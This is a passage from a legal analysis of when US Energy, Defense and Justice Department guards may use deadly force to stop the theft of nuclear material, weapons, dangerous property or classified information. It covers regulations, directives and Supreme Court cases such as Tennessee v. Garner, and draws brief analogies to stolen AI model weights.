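Roll-up also depends on what counts as an "area", which Part 1047 does not define either. If two neighboring rooms each hold 250 grams of plutonium metal, each room is in Category III, but the building is in Category II. The Department of Energy's earlier order, *Protection Program Operations* (2016), required a site to protect its material according to the total unless an analysis showed that roll-up was not credible. The 2026 order still requires sites to consider roll-up, but lets a designated federal security official decide which arrangements of material need an analysis. Neither order settles whether a guard may shoot to stop a thief leaving one of the two rooms. A site would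 be wise to settle that in its written instructions, because a guard cannot work it out during a theft.

The regulation and the table do not always match. The order requires sites to account for separated neptunium-237, a reactor by-product, as if it were special nuclear material, and a kilogram of it as metal falls in Category II. The regulation's definition covers plutonium, enriched uranium and any other material that the department formally determines to be special nuclear material under the Atomic Energy Act. This accounting requirement is not obviously such a determination, so it is doubtful that the clause covers neptunium.

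### Sites, convoys and pursuit

The department has planned to stop intruders at fixed sites well before guards would have to shoot at a departing truck. The 2000 manual required response plans that would let guards interrupt an attack before the intruders could complete it. The plans had to cover denying intruders access to the material, containing them if they reached it, recapturing a building, recovering stolen material and pursuing the thieves. The material clause can apply at any of these stages until the thieves leave the site, and the apprehension clause mainly matters after that.

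An older Department of Energy order covered off-site fresh pursuit, meaning a chase that starts at once and continues without a break. It applied the same limits on deadly force whether or not the guards had crossed into another jurisdiction. Guards had to use the minimum force needed to catch the suspect, and they had to give up the chase if the risk to themselves or the public came to outweigh the need to catch the suspect immediately. For a thief with a stolen laptop, that point might come as soon as the chase endangered pedestrians. It would come much later for someone driving away with two kilograms of plutonium, though a gun battle on a busy road could also kill bystanders.

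Nuclear weapons and large quantities of special nuclear material also travel by road, in convoys run by the department's Office of Secure Transportation. Public documents mainly describe who guards the convoys and under what authority. In 2000 the office's predecessor, based in Albuquerque, employed its couriers as special agents with federal arrest powers and had its own training academy. Part 1047 contains no separate rule on deadly force for convoys, so the agents may use it in the same five circumstances as guards at a plant. The clause on special nuclear material expressly includes shipments.

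In April 2015, the department added assaulting or impeding a federal officer to the crimes for which Part 1047 lets an officer arrest someone without a warrant. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2015), it made the change so that agents could protect shipments of "nuclear weapons, nuclear components and special nuclear materials". The department skipped the usual public comment period, citing the extraordinary sensitivity of the cargo. Only officers who are federal employees, not contractor guards, may make this arrest.

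The change concerns arrests, but it has some bearing on deadly force because agents must consider lesser means, such as arrest, before shooting. For example, if a man parks across the road in front of a convoy and shoves the agent who comes to move him, the agent can now arrest him for that.

### A weapon component, a container and a small sample

The rules are less clear about components than about complete weapons. The weapons clause covers a nuclear weapon or nuclear explosive device and does not mention parts, although the 2015 notice treats components as a separate kind of cargo. If the part is a pit, the plutonium core of a weapon, the material clause covers it. The department grades pits the same way as plutonium metal, so 400 grams in the area is enough for the clause to apply.

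The answer changes if the part is a firing set, the electronics that set off a weapon's chemical explosive. A firing set contains no special nuclear material, and neither clause covers a thief who takes one off a shelf in an ordinary storeroom. If he pulls it out of an assembled weapon, a guard has a much better argument that the exception applies, because the guard could say that the thief is sabotaging the weapon.

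In the simplest case, an unarmed employee takes a Category II container, a can with 500 grams of plutonium metal, from a vault and heads for the parking lot. The guard should order him to stop, and must use a locked gate or bare hands if either would work. If neither would, the guard may fire without having to show that the employee has a weapon or a buyer.

Whether the material clause covers a theft of 100 grams of plutonium metal depends on how much plutonium is present in the area. If the 100 grams is all the plutonium in a small laboratory, it is in Category IV and the clause does not apply. If the thief takes it from a vault that holds three kilograms, the clause does apply. This rule makes more sense from the guard's side, even though the stolen material is equally dangerous in both cases. A guard who sees a man run from a plutonium vault can't tell how much he has taken, and the man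 may have been there before.

### Classified matter

Theft of classified matter, such as a hard drive with bomb designs, is not one of the five circumstances in which section 1047.7 allows deadly force. Yet section 1047.2 lists classified matter, along with nuclear weapons and special nuclear material, among the things that the department arms its officers to protect. *Protective Force*, an archived Department of Energy page, also describes the force's job as protecting both material and classified matter from theft and sabotage.

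Part 1047 still lets the guard arrest someone for unlawfully passing on, receiving or tampering with Restricted Data, the legal category for information about nuclear weapons and the production of special nuclear material. He can also arrest someone for stealing government property. He can use reasonable physical force to make the arrest, so he can chase the thief, tackle him and take back the drive. If the thief draws a gun, the ordinary right of self-defense applies.

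The apprehension clause probably does not permit deadly force to stop the theft of a drive holding a bomb design. It covers a person who "otherwise indicates" that he poses a significant threat of death unless caught without delay. A lawyer could plausibly argue that a thief meets this test if the design is complete and he has said that he will send it to terrorists. But the design would endanger no one until the terrorists had plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the department wrote separate clauses for stealing those. The rule also mentions classified matter in its scope but leaves it out of the list, which is hard to explain if the theft of dangerous information were enough.

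The omission was probably deliberate, since the Atomic Energy Commission's 1974 handbook had supported shooting to protect classified information. It is also consistent with the rest of Part 1047, which covers arrests as well as shooting, because an officer can protect something without having a right to kill for it. Of all the property in the rule, the hard drive is the most like a stolen file of model weights, because in both cases the thief wants the information rather than the object. If a laboratory kept model weights as classified matter at an Energy Department site, Part 1047 would not let its guards shoot someone merely for walking out with them.

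Order 470.7 also requires sites to protect chemical and radiological material, as well as select agents and toxins, which are germs and poisons the federal government lists as especially dangerous. As with information, Section 1047.7 has no clause on stealing them. A guard could shoot a thief who was about to open a vial of a deadly germ in a crowded room, because that would put people in imminent danger. Shooting a thief who was quietly taking the vial home would be harder to justify. So the property that guards may use deadly force to protect from theft does not include everything at the department's sites that could kill many people.

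### The rule for the oil reserve

The Department of Energy issued a separate rule for the Strategic Petroleum Reserve in November 1991, six years after the nuclear one. Officers there carry guns under a different statute. Section 1049.7 of the department's rules lets them use deadly force only against imminent threats to people at the reserve, not to save the oil.

The oil rule also has no apprehension clause, so it gives officers no written authority to shoot a fleeing attacker who no longer threatens anyone at the reserve. The nuclear rule might give them that authority. Officers at the reserve must also give a verbal warning if feasible, and may not fire warning shots "under any circumstances".

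An oil officer on duty, however, can arrest someone for any federal felony, subject to conditions on what the officer has seen or has good reason to believe, while a nuclear guard can use his federal arrest power only for the crimes listed in Part 1047. The department was therefore willing to give oil officers wide powers, but not the power to shoot just to protect property.

After a shooting, the oil rule requires the department to suspend the officer's authority to carry a gun while a committee investigates, and headquarters must be told immediately. The final section states that the rule is internal guidance and gives nobody rights enforceable in court. Part 1047 has no similar disclaimer.

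### Order 470.7

On August 5, 2026, the department approved Order 470.7, which combined much of its security policy in one document and canceled eight earlier orders, including Hojnacke's *Protective Force Operations* (2021), the previous order on guards. The change was part of a wider effort to reduce paperwork at the national laboratories. ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026) reports that the department revised or canceled about 58 directives in the first phase. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), officials said they aimed to remove outdated and duplicative requirements so that scientists could spend more time on their work, while keeping rigorous security standards.

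The order replaces detailed national requirements with goals that each site meets in its own way, subject to approval by a designated federal official. The Department of Energy had already done something similar in one office, where its August 2025 order, *Office of Nuclear Energy Safeguards and Security* (2025), gave local managers significant authority over security decisions.

Contractors do not have to follow the new order until the department writes it into their contracts. This happened quickly at Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, where the contract list shows the new order replacing the 2021 order on August 18.

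Order 470.7 requires each site to write its own rules of engagement, but it does not change when a guard may shoot under federal regulations. It requires contractors to follow Parts 1047 and 1049, and it lets a site depart from a regulation only if the regulation's own procedures or the department's lawyers allow it. The rules of engagement must set clear conditions for deadly force, taking account of what the site protects and "incorporating the concept of hostile intent". The federal security official and the local office of the general counsel must approve them. The site must also write procedures for chasing suspects across jurisdictional lines and for what officers do after a shooting, including how they preserve evidence.

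Both rules of engagement and hostile intent were in use before 2026. Inspectors were using rules of engagement as a reference document years earlier. Oak Ridge Today reported that the department's Inspector General had found controls on drones at Y-12, the uranium plant in Tennessee, that included deadly force if guards determined there was hostile intent.

The order itself does not define hostile intent. In military use, the phrase usually means that someone is about to use force. That fits a truck accelerating toward a guard post, but not an unarmed employee walking to his car with a can of plutonium. If a site required guards to see signs of imminent violence before they fired, its rules would forbid most of what the material clause allows. The site could avoid this by treating any attempt to remove a Category II quantity as hostile intent in itself, but then the phrase would add almost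 nothing to the regulation. Since each site writes its own rules, guards at two plants could have different instructions for the same situation.

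## Defense Department rules for vital assets and inherently dangerous property

Like the Energy Department's guards, the Defense Department's guards protect nuclear weapons, but they also protect missiles, nerve agent and rooms containing secret codes, so the department needs a broader rule. Its rule sets no quantities and instead defines three categories of property by the harm that theft or damage would cause. The President or a commander decides what belongs in each category.

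The rule is paragraph 3.4.e of the Department of Defense's Directive 5210.56, *Arming and the Use of Force* (2016). An administrative change in November 2020 updated job titles and references. The department, which now uses the name Department of War, still listed that version as current in its official *DoW Directives* on August 13, 2026. An April 2026 memo on privately owned guns concerns a different part of the directive.

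The directive is internal policy, unlike Part 1047, which is a federal regulation. It covers troops and civilian employees who carry guns for security, police or investigative work, such as guards at an ammunition depot. It does not apply to military operations under rules of engagement, such as combat.

### When a guard may fire

A guard may use deadly force against someone he reasonably believes poses an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm. The department's property exception consists of three more clauses, which allow deadly force to prevent the actual theft or sabotage of an asset vital to national security, the actual theft or sabotage of inherently dangerous property, or the sabotage or destruction of national critical infrastructure. None of these clauses requires the intruder to have a weapon.

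The guard must always act reasonably. He must give a spoken warning before using deadly force if the situation permits and the warning would not unreasonably increase the danger. He should use lesser force if he could reasonably expect it to achieve the same result without unreasonably increasing the danger to guards or others.

This is a mild version of the necessity requirement. In 1992 the Department of Defense allowed deadly force only as a last resort, under "conditions of extreme necessity", a phrase the Energy Department still uses. The softer wording may matter little in practice, because each service can impose stricter limits. The Department of the Air Force's *Arming and Use of Force* (2025), for example, still allows deadly force only when all lesser means have failed or a guard cannot reasonably use them.

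The directive's list is also more loosely drafted than the Energy Department's. It begins with "including, but not limited to", which could suggest that guards may shoot to protect other property too. However, an earlier sentence in the same paragraph allows deadly force only against imminent threats to people or in the listed circumstances. The two sentences do not fit together well, and a guard who shot someone to protect an unlisted kind of property would be relying on the weaker one.

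The directive applies to contractors who must carry guns, but its property clauses give permission to "authorized DoD personnel", and the glossary limits "DoD personnel" to troops and the department's civilian employees. The Department of the Navy's *Arming and the Use of Force* (2019) addresses this gap by requiring the Navy to write the applicable rules into its contracts with guard companies. Such a contract cannot by itself exempt a guard from a state's homicide law.

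### Vital, dangerous and critical property

The directive's glossary defines the three categories as follows:

| Category | Who decides | What the property must be | What a guard may prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets vital to national security | The President | Property of the department or anyone else whose theft or sabotage would seriously jeopardize a national defense mission and create an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm | Actual theft or sabotage |
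| Inherently dangerous property | The commander on the scene | Property that would create an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm in the hands of an unauthorized person | Actual theft or sabotage |
| National critical infrastructure | The President | Public utilities or similar infrastructure vital to public health or safety, where damage would create an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm | Sabotage or destruction |

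Property can be a vital asset only if its loss would both jeopardize a defense mission and put lives in imminent danger. Thieves who drained the only fuel tank at a remote airfield might ground a squadron and jeopardize a mission, but the fuel could not be a vital asset if its loss put no lives in imminent danger. Like the crude oil in the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, it would be important property that guards may not kill to protect.

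The glossary's examples of vital assets are nuclear weapons, nuclear command and control facilities, special nuclear material, and certain restricted areas. The President may also designate property as vital if it does not belong to the department. In principle that could include a private company's property, such as an AI developer's data center, but the directive would not authorize the company's own guards to shoot.

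Property can be inherently dangerous even if no defense mission depends on it. The Defense Department's examples are portable missiles, rockets, arms, ammunition, explosives, chemical agents, dangerous germs and toxins, and special nuclear material. Many are ordinary military stores. A crate of rifles is easy to replace, and its loss would not weaken the country's defenses, but a thief could use the rifles to shoot people the same day.

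Special nuclear material is an example of both vital assets and inherently dangerous property, so a commander could treat plutonium as inherently dangerous even if the President had never designated it. The directive has no equivalent of the Energy Department's Category II threshold, so the commander must judge whether the amount and form of the material would create an imminent threat to life. This approach is more flexible than a table of weights, but its application is harder for a guard to predict.

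The infrastructure clause does not cover theft. A dam or a water treatment plant cannot be stolen, and the danger comes from its failure rather than from a thief possessing it. The clause covers "destruction" as well as sabotage, so it may apply to someone who wrecks a water plant for a reason other than disrupting it.

### "Imminent" threats and "actual" theft

All three definitions depend on an imminent threat. The directive defines "imminent" as a level of certainty that something is ready to happen, and adds that this is "more likely tied to circumstances rather than a fixed period of time". A man who is not pointing a gun may still pose an imminent danger if he is running toward a place where the guard has reason to believe there is a gun.

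The threat in that example is a few seconds away, but the threat from stolen property may be much further off. Someone who steals nerve agent today may plan to release it next month, and a thief with plutonium would need weeks or longer to make a bomb. If "imminent" meant "within minutes", plutonium could hardly qualify as an example in either category. The department must therefore be counting a threat as imminent when the theft would remove the last reliable chance to prevent the harm, even if the harm would come later. By the same reasoning, a captive might be allowed to fight back days before a planned murder.

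That reading makes sense of the examples, but it stretches the words "ready to happen". It could also make the requirement nearly meaningless, since almost anything dangerous becomes a threat once a thief has it. The examples of dangerous property provide some limit, because most of them can kill people as they are or with very little preparation. Special nuclear material and some germs are the clearest exceptions.

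The 2016 definition of "imminent" replaced one that focused more on what the guard knew. Under the Department of Defense's *Carrying of Firearms and the Use of Force by DoD Personnel* (2011), whether a threat was imminent depended on all the circumstances known to personnel at the time, and "imminent" did not necessarily mean "immediate" or "instantaneous". The Air Force still uses similar wording and adds that a person may be an imminent threat if he can kill or seriously injure someone and shows that he intends to.

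An unarmed employee leaving with a can of plutonium might not meet the Air Force's test, because he may never have shown any wish to hurt anyone. The property clauses don't require him to have shown one, because the President or a commander has already decided that the property would create the threat. The guard only has to judge what the employee is doing with it.

The word "actual" limits what counts as theft, but the directive does not define it. The phrase "prevent the actual theft" is awkward because a guard can only prevent a theft that is not yet complete, so the most sensible reading is that the theft must be under way. A man who climbs the outer fence of a missile depot and walks toward the bunkers may be planning to steal a missile, but he may also be a protester or drunk. The guard can challenge and detain him. If he comes out of a bunker with a missile on his shoulder and will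 not stop, the theft is plainly actual. It is less clear what the guard may do while the man is drilling through the lock, though by then it would be hard to call the theft a mere suspicion.

### From "property or information" to presidential designation

The Army's 1983 rule, *Use of Force by Personnel Engaged in Law Enforcement and Security Duties*, allowed soldiers and guards to use deadly force, if lesser means would not work, to prevent "threatened theft, damage, or espionage" aimed at property or information that a commander had designated as vital to national security. It also allowed deadly force to protect property or information that was only "substantially important", but the theft, damage or espionage had to be actual. Nobody's life had to be at risk in either case.

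The rule also covered some people who had not taken anything. A guard could shoot to prevent the escape of an intruder whose unauthorized presence near vital property or information posed a reasonable threat of theft, sabotage or espionage. For example, the rule could justify shooting a man who ran out of a code room empty-handed, if nothing else would stop him, because he might have read the codes.

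The 1992 directive was much narrower. It required actual theft or sabotage, dropped espionage, and had no lower level for property that was merely important. It also replaced the phrase "property or information" with "assets". But officials could still designate an asset as vital if its "loss, damage, or compromise" would seriously jeopardize a defense mission, and a secret is compromised when an unauthorized person learns it. The examples included restricted areas containing "sensitive codes, or special access programs", so the directive still protected some places because of the information in them.

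The Department of the Army's *Carrying of Firearms and Use of Force for Law Enforcement and Security* (1993) put the 1992 directive into effect and reprinted it as an appendix, but the Army's old rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. For the next 25 years, the rule printed in the Code gave much broader permission to shoot than Defense Department policy allowed.

In December 2015, the Department of the Army's *Carrying of Firearms and Use of Force for Law Enforcement, Security, Counterintelligence* (2015) proposed removing the references to threatened theft, espionage and information from the Army's rule in the Code. But it copied the vital-asset clause almost word for word from the 1992 directive, which the Defense Department had already replaced. The Army never put the proposed text in the Code. On May 29, 2018, it removed the existing rule, calling it unnecessary internal policy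 in a notice also titled *Use of Force by Personnel Engaged in Law Enforcement and Security Duties*. The Army said it would continue to publish its guidance in its own regulation.

Between 1992 and 2011, the department made two more important changes. By 2011 only the President could designate a vital asset, and the President had to determine that its theft or sabotage would create an imminent threat to life as well as jeopardize a mission. The 2011 directive canceled a November 2001 version and a July 2006 memo on the use of force, either of which may have introduced the changes. The definition also dropped the word "compromise." A secret no longer qualified if its disclosure would ruin a military plan but would not put anyone in imminent danger.

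The department also restricted shooting at people who are running away. The 1992 directive let guards use deadly force to catch someone who had stolen a vital asset or dangerous property. Under the 2016 directive, the person must have committed an offense that involved or threatened serious injury or death, and the escape must pose an actual or imminent threat to people nearby. If a thief drops a stolen missile and runs, the guard may not shoot him just because he stole it. The Energy Department's apprehension clause, read literally, still allows guards to shoot a thief who drops stolen plutonium and runs.

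Other changes widened the exception. The 2011 directive included critical infrastructure, property outside the department, and germs and toxins, which the 1992 directive did not mention. It also listed special nuclear material as both a vital asset and inherently dangerous property, while the 1992 directive gave it only as an example of dangerous property. The 2016 directive kept these provisions.

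The examples of sensitive codes and special access programs have been in the rules since 1992. The department does not explain what the codes are, but codes used to control nuclear weapons would fit the definition well, since their theft could threaten both a defense mission and many lives. These examples are the closest that current American rules come to permitting someone to kill a person for stealing information. Strictly, though, they describe restricted areas that contain codes or programs, and the President must still find that a theft would put lives in imminent danger. Guards may carry guns to protect ordinary classified information, but the directive does not let them shoot someone merely for stealing it.

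### How designation works

Under the directive, the President designates the vital assets and the guards protect them. The services' own instructions describe a less direct process. The Department of the Navy requires its senior officials, including the Chief of Naval Operations and the Commandant of the Marine Corps, to keep current lists of the Navy assets designated as vital and to let other parts of the Defense Department see the lists.

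The Navy's instruction does not specify who adds an asset to a list. Its glossary repeats the directive's definition, in which the President designates the asset, but its main text requires only that assets "shall be specifically designated". The 1992 directive used the same phrase and gave the President no role in designating assets, so the phrase may be left over from the older policy.

The Navy's procedure is consistent with presidential designation if the officials only record decisions that the President has already made. That may well be what happens, since the President could have approved broad classes, such as nuclear weapons, and left the services to identify the particular ships and rooms that fall within them. However, the 2011 directive, the 2016 directive and the Navy's instruction do not list a presidential order among their references, so the published rules do not show how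 the President makes these decisions. A room that an admiral added to the list on his own authority would not meet the directive's definition, but a guard would have no easy way to know that.

The Air Force's instruction allows deadly force to protect vital assets, dangerous property and critical infrastructure, but it takes its definitions of those terms from a different document, a 2005 Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction on the use of force. The Air Force's glossary covers infrastructure if the President has determined that damage "could" create an imminent threat to life, while the directive requires that it "would". A President's determination that a blackout might kill people, but probably would not, could meet the Air Force's wording but not the directive's.

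Commanders have more control over what counts as inherently dangerous property. The directive lets the commander on the scene decide, possibly during a theft. The Marine Corps' *Arming of Law Enforcement and Security Personnel and the Use of Force* (2013), written under the 2011 directive, instead told commanders to classify dangerous property in writing. That was sensible, because a guard who sees someone carrying a crate out of a warehouse does not have time to ask a commander whether the contents are inherently dangerous.

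The Marine Corps order also included a form on which each guard acknowledged the rules. One line covered deadly force to protect "properly designated assets vital to national security". According to the form, breaking the rules could lead to criminal penalties, but a guard would normally have to rely on his superiors' word that an asset was properly designated. The order did not apply to nuclear weapons, which had a separate security policy.

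### Four thefts

The directive lists portable missiles among its examples of dangerous property, and one person with a working shoulder-fired missile could shoot down an airliner. A guard may shoot an unarmed soldier who takes one from a bunker and ignores orders to stop, if no lesser force would reasonably work. The case is harder if the missile lacks the part that fires it. The 1992 directive gave "operable weapons" as its example. The current definition does not use the word "operable", but a missile that could not be fired would be much less of an imminent threat.

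The case becomes harder if the soldier puts the missile in a car and drives away. The Department of Defense forbids guards to fire solely to disable a moving vehicle that poses no threat. They may fire at a driver only to prevent death or serious injury, and only if the benefit to public safety appears to outweigh risks such as a crash. The guard could argue that a car carrying a stolen missile is a threat to airline passengers. That argument fits the definition of dangerous property, but the vehicle rule does not mention property. The 2011 version referred to vehicles that threatened the department's assets, so the omission may be deliberate.

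The directive lists chemical agents as examples of inherently dangerous property but does not set a minimum amount or strength. A few milliliters of pure nerve agent could kill many people. A very dilute solution for testing detectors might be too weak to create an imminent threat, and a commander could reasonably leave it out of the category. A guard who sees only a man running from the laboratory with a vial would have to rely on what his commander had decided about the laboratory's stock.

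Shooting could also break the vial and release the agent. The directive's requirement that force be reasonable covers this risk, and surrounding the thief might be better than firing. For operations to protect or recover lethal chemical agents and nuclear weapons, the Department of the Air Force adds that the safety of bystanders and hostages may affect whether deadly force is reasonable, but that their presence must not deter guards from taking appropriate measures. Guards may find this the hardest instruction in these rules to follow, because protecting the public from a stolen weapon could mean endangering the people next to it.

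Unlike the Energy Department's rule, the Defense Department's also covers germs. A Defense Department guard may shoot someone quietly stealing a vial of germs if the germs are inherently dangerous property and nothing less would stop the theft.

Copper from an electrical substation is not inherently dangerous, and the infrastructure clause does not cover theft. But suppose a man is cutting out the copper grounding wires to sell as scrap, which could cause a blackout at a hospital. He is damaging the substation and might be destroying part of it. The clause could apply, but only if the President has designated the substation and determined that damage to it would create an imminent threat to life.

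Even at a designated substation, shooting a scrap thief would rarely be reasonable. He wants to sell the wire, so he will probably run when a guard shouts at him. A saboteur might look the same through the fence but would be more likely to keep cutting. If the department owns the substation, the guard may use lesser force to prevent its destruction, so he can tackle either man. A private utility's guard would have to follow state law instead.

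The hardest case is a laptop from a special access program, a classified program whose secrets are open only to people specifically approved for it, even among those with a high security clearance. The directive does not make every such program a vital asset. If a contractor walks out with the laptop and the President has not designated the area it came from, a guard may use reasonable lesser force to stop him but may not shoot him for stealing it. A sign on the door warning that guards may use deadly force would not change that.

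If the President has designated the area, the guard has a much stronger case, but it is still unclear what counts as the vital asset. It makes more sense to limit the asset to the things that make the room vital, because if it included everything in the room, the clause would cover the theft of a stapler. The laptop may hold attack plans or the program's holiday schedule, and the guard cannot tell which from the corridor. He is in much the same position as a guard who sees a man run from a plutonium vault, except that office workers ordinarily carry laptops out of buildings.

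A commander might also treat the laptop as inherently dangerous property, because the directive's list of examples is not complete. If the laptop held the names and addresses of informants whom a hostile government would kill as soon as it identified them, that information could create an imminent threat to life in the wrong hands. A new radar design probably could not, however valuable it was. The same test would apply to a stolen AI model.

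The 1983 rule allowed deadly force against espionage, so it would have covered a spy who photographs the laptop's screen and leaves the machine on the desk. The current clauses cover only theft and sabotage. The spy has not damaged anything, and it is doubtful that he has stolen anything.

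## Tennessee v. Garner and the constitutional test

A federal rule can permit a shooting that the Constitution forbids. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable seizures, and an officer who shoots someone to stop him has seized him. A soldier or federal officer who fires at a thief must therefore meet the courts' test of reasonableness as well as his department's rule. Contractor guards probably must too, because they make arrests under federal authority. The test comes mainly from Tennessee v. Garner, a case about the shooting of a 15-year-old burglar.

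### The shooting of Edward Garner

On the night of October 3, 1974, two Memphis police officers, Elton Hymon and Leslie Wright, answered a call about a prowler. A woman told them that someone was breaking into the house next door. Hymon went behind the house, heard a door slam and saw someone run across the yard to a six-foot chain-link fence. With a flashlight, he could see the suspect's face and hands. He saw no weapon and was "reasonably sure" that the suspect was unarmed. Hymon told him to halt. When the suspect began to climb, Hymon shot him in the back of the head, convinced that the suspect would escape once over the fence. The suspect, Edward Garner, who had taken a purse and ten dollars, died on the operating table.

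Tennessee law let an officer use "all the necessary means" to arrest a suspect who fled after a warning, and a grand jury took no action against Hymon. Garner's father sued over the violation of his son's constitutional rights. He lost in the trial court but won on appeal, and in March 1985 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him, six to three, in *Tennessee v. Garner*.

Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, weighed the suspect's interest in his life against the government's interest in catching him. Killing a suspect prevents a trial, so White thought it a self-defeating way to enforce the law. Tennessee argued that suspects surrender more readily if they know they may be shot. White found that the evidence did not support this, and that only 7.5 percent of police policies still expressly allowed officers to shoot any fleeing felon. The common-law rule had allowed it, but dated from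 a time when nearly all felonies carried the death penalty and officers did not carry handguns.

Under Garner, an officer may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if nothing less will stop him and there is probable cause to think him dangerous to the officer or to other people. The danger must amount to "a significant threat of death or serious physical injury". Probable cause means reasonable grounds based on facts, which is more than a hunch but less than proof. A suspect meets the test if he threatens the officer with a weapon, or if there is probable cause to believe he has committed a crime involving serious physical harm or the threat of it. The officer must give a warning where feasible. The Court left the Tennessee statute in force against dangerous suspects and held it invalid only for suspects like Garner.

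Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, joined by Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justice William Rehnquist. Citing the same government bulletin about burglary, White noted that only 3.8 percent of burglaries between 1973 and 1982 involved violent crime, and O'Connor that burglars had committed 2.8 million violent crimes over the same period, including three-fifths of all rapes in the home. The figures are consistent because there were more than 70 million burglaries. White was considering the typical burglar, while O'Connor was considering the total harm burglars do. Nuclear theft poses the same problem in a more extreme form, since most thieves might never hurt anyone but one might kill thousands.

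O'Connor also argued that a legislature may decide in advance that shooting certain suspects will generally protect the public, and that a suspect can save his life by obeying the order to halt. She thought the majority's test would encourage judges to second-guess officers' quick decisions.

### Graham v. Connor and Barnes v. Felix

According to FindLaw's summary of Graham v. Connor (1989), the Supreme Court held that "objective reasonableness" governs every claim of excessive force during an arrest or stop, whether or not the force is deadly. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, had hurried into a North Carolina convenience store for orange juice, seen a long line and hurried out. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was riding in. Graham suffered a broken foot and other injuries in the encounter. The lower courts required him to prove that the officers had acted maliciously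 and sadistically, but the Supreme Court rejected that requirement.

Judges must ask what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done, without hindsight. They consider how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat to the officers or others, and whether he was resisting or fleeing. A guard who shoots a man carrying a plutonium container might be within the law even if the container turns out to be empty, as long as the guard's mistake was reasonable. The seriousness of nuclear theft weighs in the guard's favor, but the man may not have posed an immediate threat.

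In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court settled how much of an encounter judges should consider. In April 2016, Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway outside Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. Felix told Barnes to get out, but Barnes restarted the car. As it began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill, and two seconds later he fired the first of two shots into the car. Barnes stopped the car before he died. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to a moving car and could reasonably fear for his life.

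The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was too narrow. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the inquiry "has no time limit", because earlier events can make ambiguous behavior look threatening or innocent. A guard has more reason to fear a man hurrying across the yard with a can if an alarm has just sounded in a plutonium vault, and less if the guard knows that the site is holding a drill.

The Court did not decide whether a shooting is harder to justify when the officer created the danger himself, as Felix arguably did by jumping onto the car. The same question would arise if a guard stepped in front of a truck carrying stolen plutonium and then shot the driver because the truck was about to hit him. The guard might have a stronger defense if he relied on the danger posed by the plutonium rather than the danger to himself.

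### The Justice Department's policy

The FBI and other Justice Department agencies follow a deadly-force policy that is stricter than the Constitution requires. In 1992 an FBI sniper killed an unarmed woman during a standoff at Ruby Ridge, Idaho. A review of the incident, reprinted in Famous Trials' *Recommendations*, recommended a single standard for all federal law enforcement agencies. In October 1995, FBI Director Louis Freeh presented a uniform policy for Justice Department agencies (Department of Justice, *Resolution 14*, 1995), and the Department of the Treasury (1995) published one for its agencies.

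The Department of Justice's *Use of Deadly Force* (1995) allowed deadly force only when an officer reasonably believed that someone posed an imminent danger of death or serious physical injury. An officer could shoot a fleeing suspect only if the suspect had committed a violent or threatening felony and his escape would put someone in imminent danger. The policy had no exception for property of any kind.

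The department did have one rule that resembled a property exception. If lesser force seemed insufficient, an officer could shoot a prisoner escaping from a secure prison without evidence that that prisoner was dangerous, because the department had already judged such prisoners dangerous as a group. The permission generally ended once the prisoner was clear of the prison and its surroundings. This rule is only a rough precedent for the nuclear rules. Most of these prisoners had been convicted, and courts judge force against convicted prisoners under the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishment, instead of the Fourth.

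The Department of Justice's *Commentary Regarding the Use of Deadly Force in Non-Custodial Situations* (1995) describes "imminent" as elastic and broader than "immediate". Its example, which the Defense Department also uses, is a suspect running to where a gun may be. That danger is seconds away, whereas thieves would need weeks or months to build a bomb.

Later versions moved further from a property exception. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice’s Law Enforcement and Corrections Components’ Use-of-Force* (2023) notes that a May 2022 update revised an 18-year-old policy. The department updated the part on deadly force again in January 2025, keeping the test of imminent danger and forbidding deadly force used solely to stop a fleeing suspect. The 2025 version also directs officers not to use deadly force against people who threaten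 only themselves or property, unless they pose an imminent danger to the officer or to others "in close proximity".

If an unarmed employee drove off with a can of plutonium and nothing else would stop him, an Energy Department guard at the gate could shoot under the guard's rule. An FBI agent at the same gate could argue that a plutonium thief threatens more than property, but the agent would still have to show an imminent danger to someone, which is hard to do when the people a bomb might kill are somewhere else.

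This difference does not make the guard's rule unconstitutional. The 1995 commentary states that the policy was deliberately set below the constitutional limit on force, so the policy is poor evidence of where that limit lies.

### The footnote to the Energy Department's rule

The Energy Department proposed its rule on July 31, 1984, eight months before the Garner decision, and published the final version on July 31, 1985, four months after the decision. The only comments were hearing testimony from three parties and two written submissions, all on behalf of contractors or guard unions.

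The Department of Energy (1985) explained in the preamble to its final rule why it had changed the proposal. It dropped a requirement that guards shoot to disable because police normally fire at the center of the body. It also dropped a clause on "inherently dangerous property", a category the Defense Department still uses, after several commenters called it vague and unnecessary. Other commenters said that a guard in an emergency could not work out the exact category of the material someone was taking, so the department made the rule for such material depend on what the guard reasonably believes is in the area.

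One commenter objected that some states do not allow deadly force merely to protect property. The department replied that special nuclear material is unlike ordinary property because someone could use it as a contaminant or in an explosive device, and that stealing it amounts to a "dangerous felony" under those states' laws. It then summarized Garner and said its policy was consistent with the decision, but did not explain how.

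The department supplies the missing step in the footnote that follows the rule's apprehension clause in the Code of Federal Regulations. That clause lets a guard shoot someone who is fleeing after one of the listed offenses, and the footnote states that the department considers these offenses "to pose a significant threat of death or serious bodily harm". This is nearly the language of Garner, but Garner requires the officer to have probable cause to believe that the suspect poses the threat. The footnote attributes the threat to the offense and gives only the department's belief.

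The Department of Energy evidently thought that Garner applied to its guards. When it wrote the oil reserve's rule six years later, in its *Guidelines for the Exercise of Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force* (1991), it stated that the limits on deadly force followed current case law and police practice. It apparently applied the same constitutional test to both kinds of property and concluded that a plutonium thief is dangerous but an oil thief is not. Judges would probably respect its knowledge of plutonium but decide for themselves what the Fourth Amendment requires.

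### Judging the theft or judging the thief

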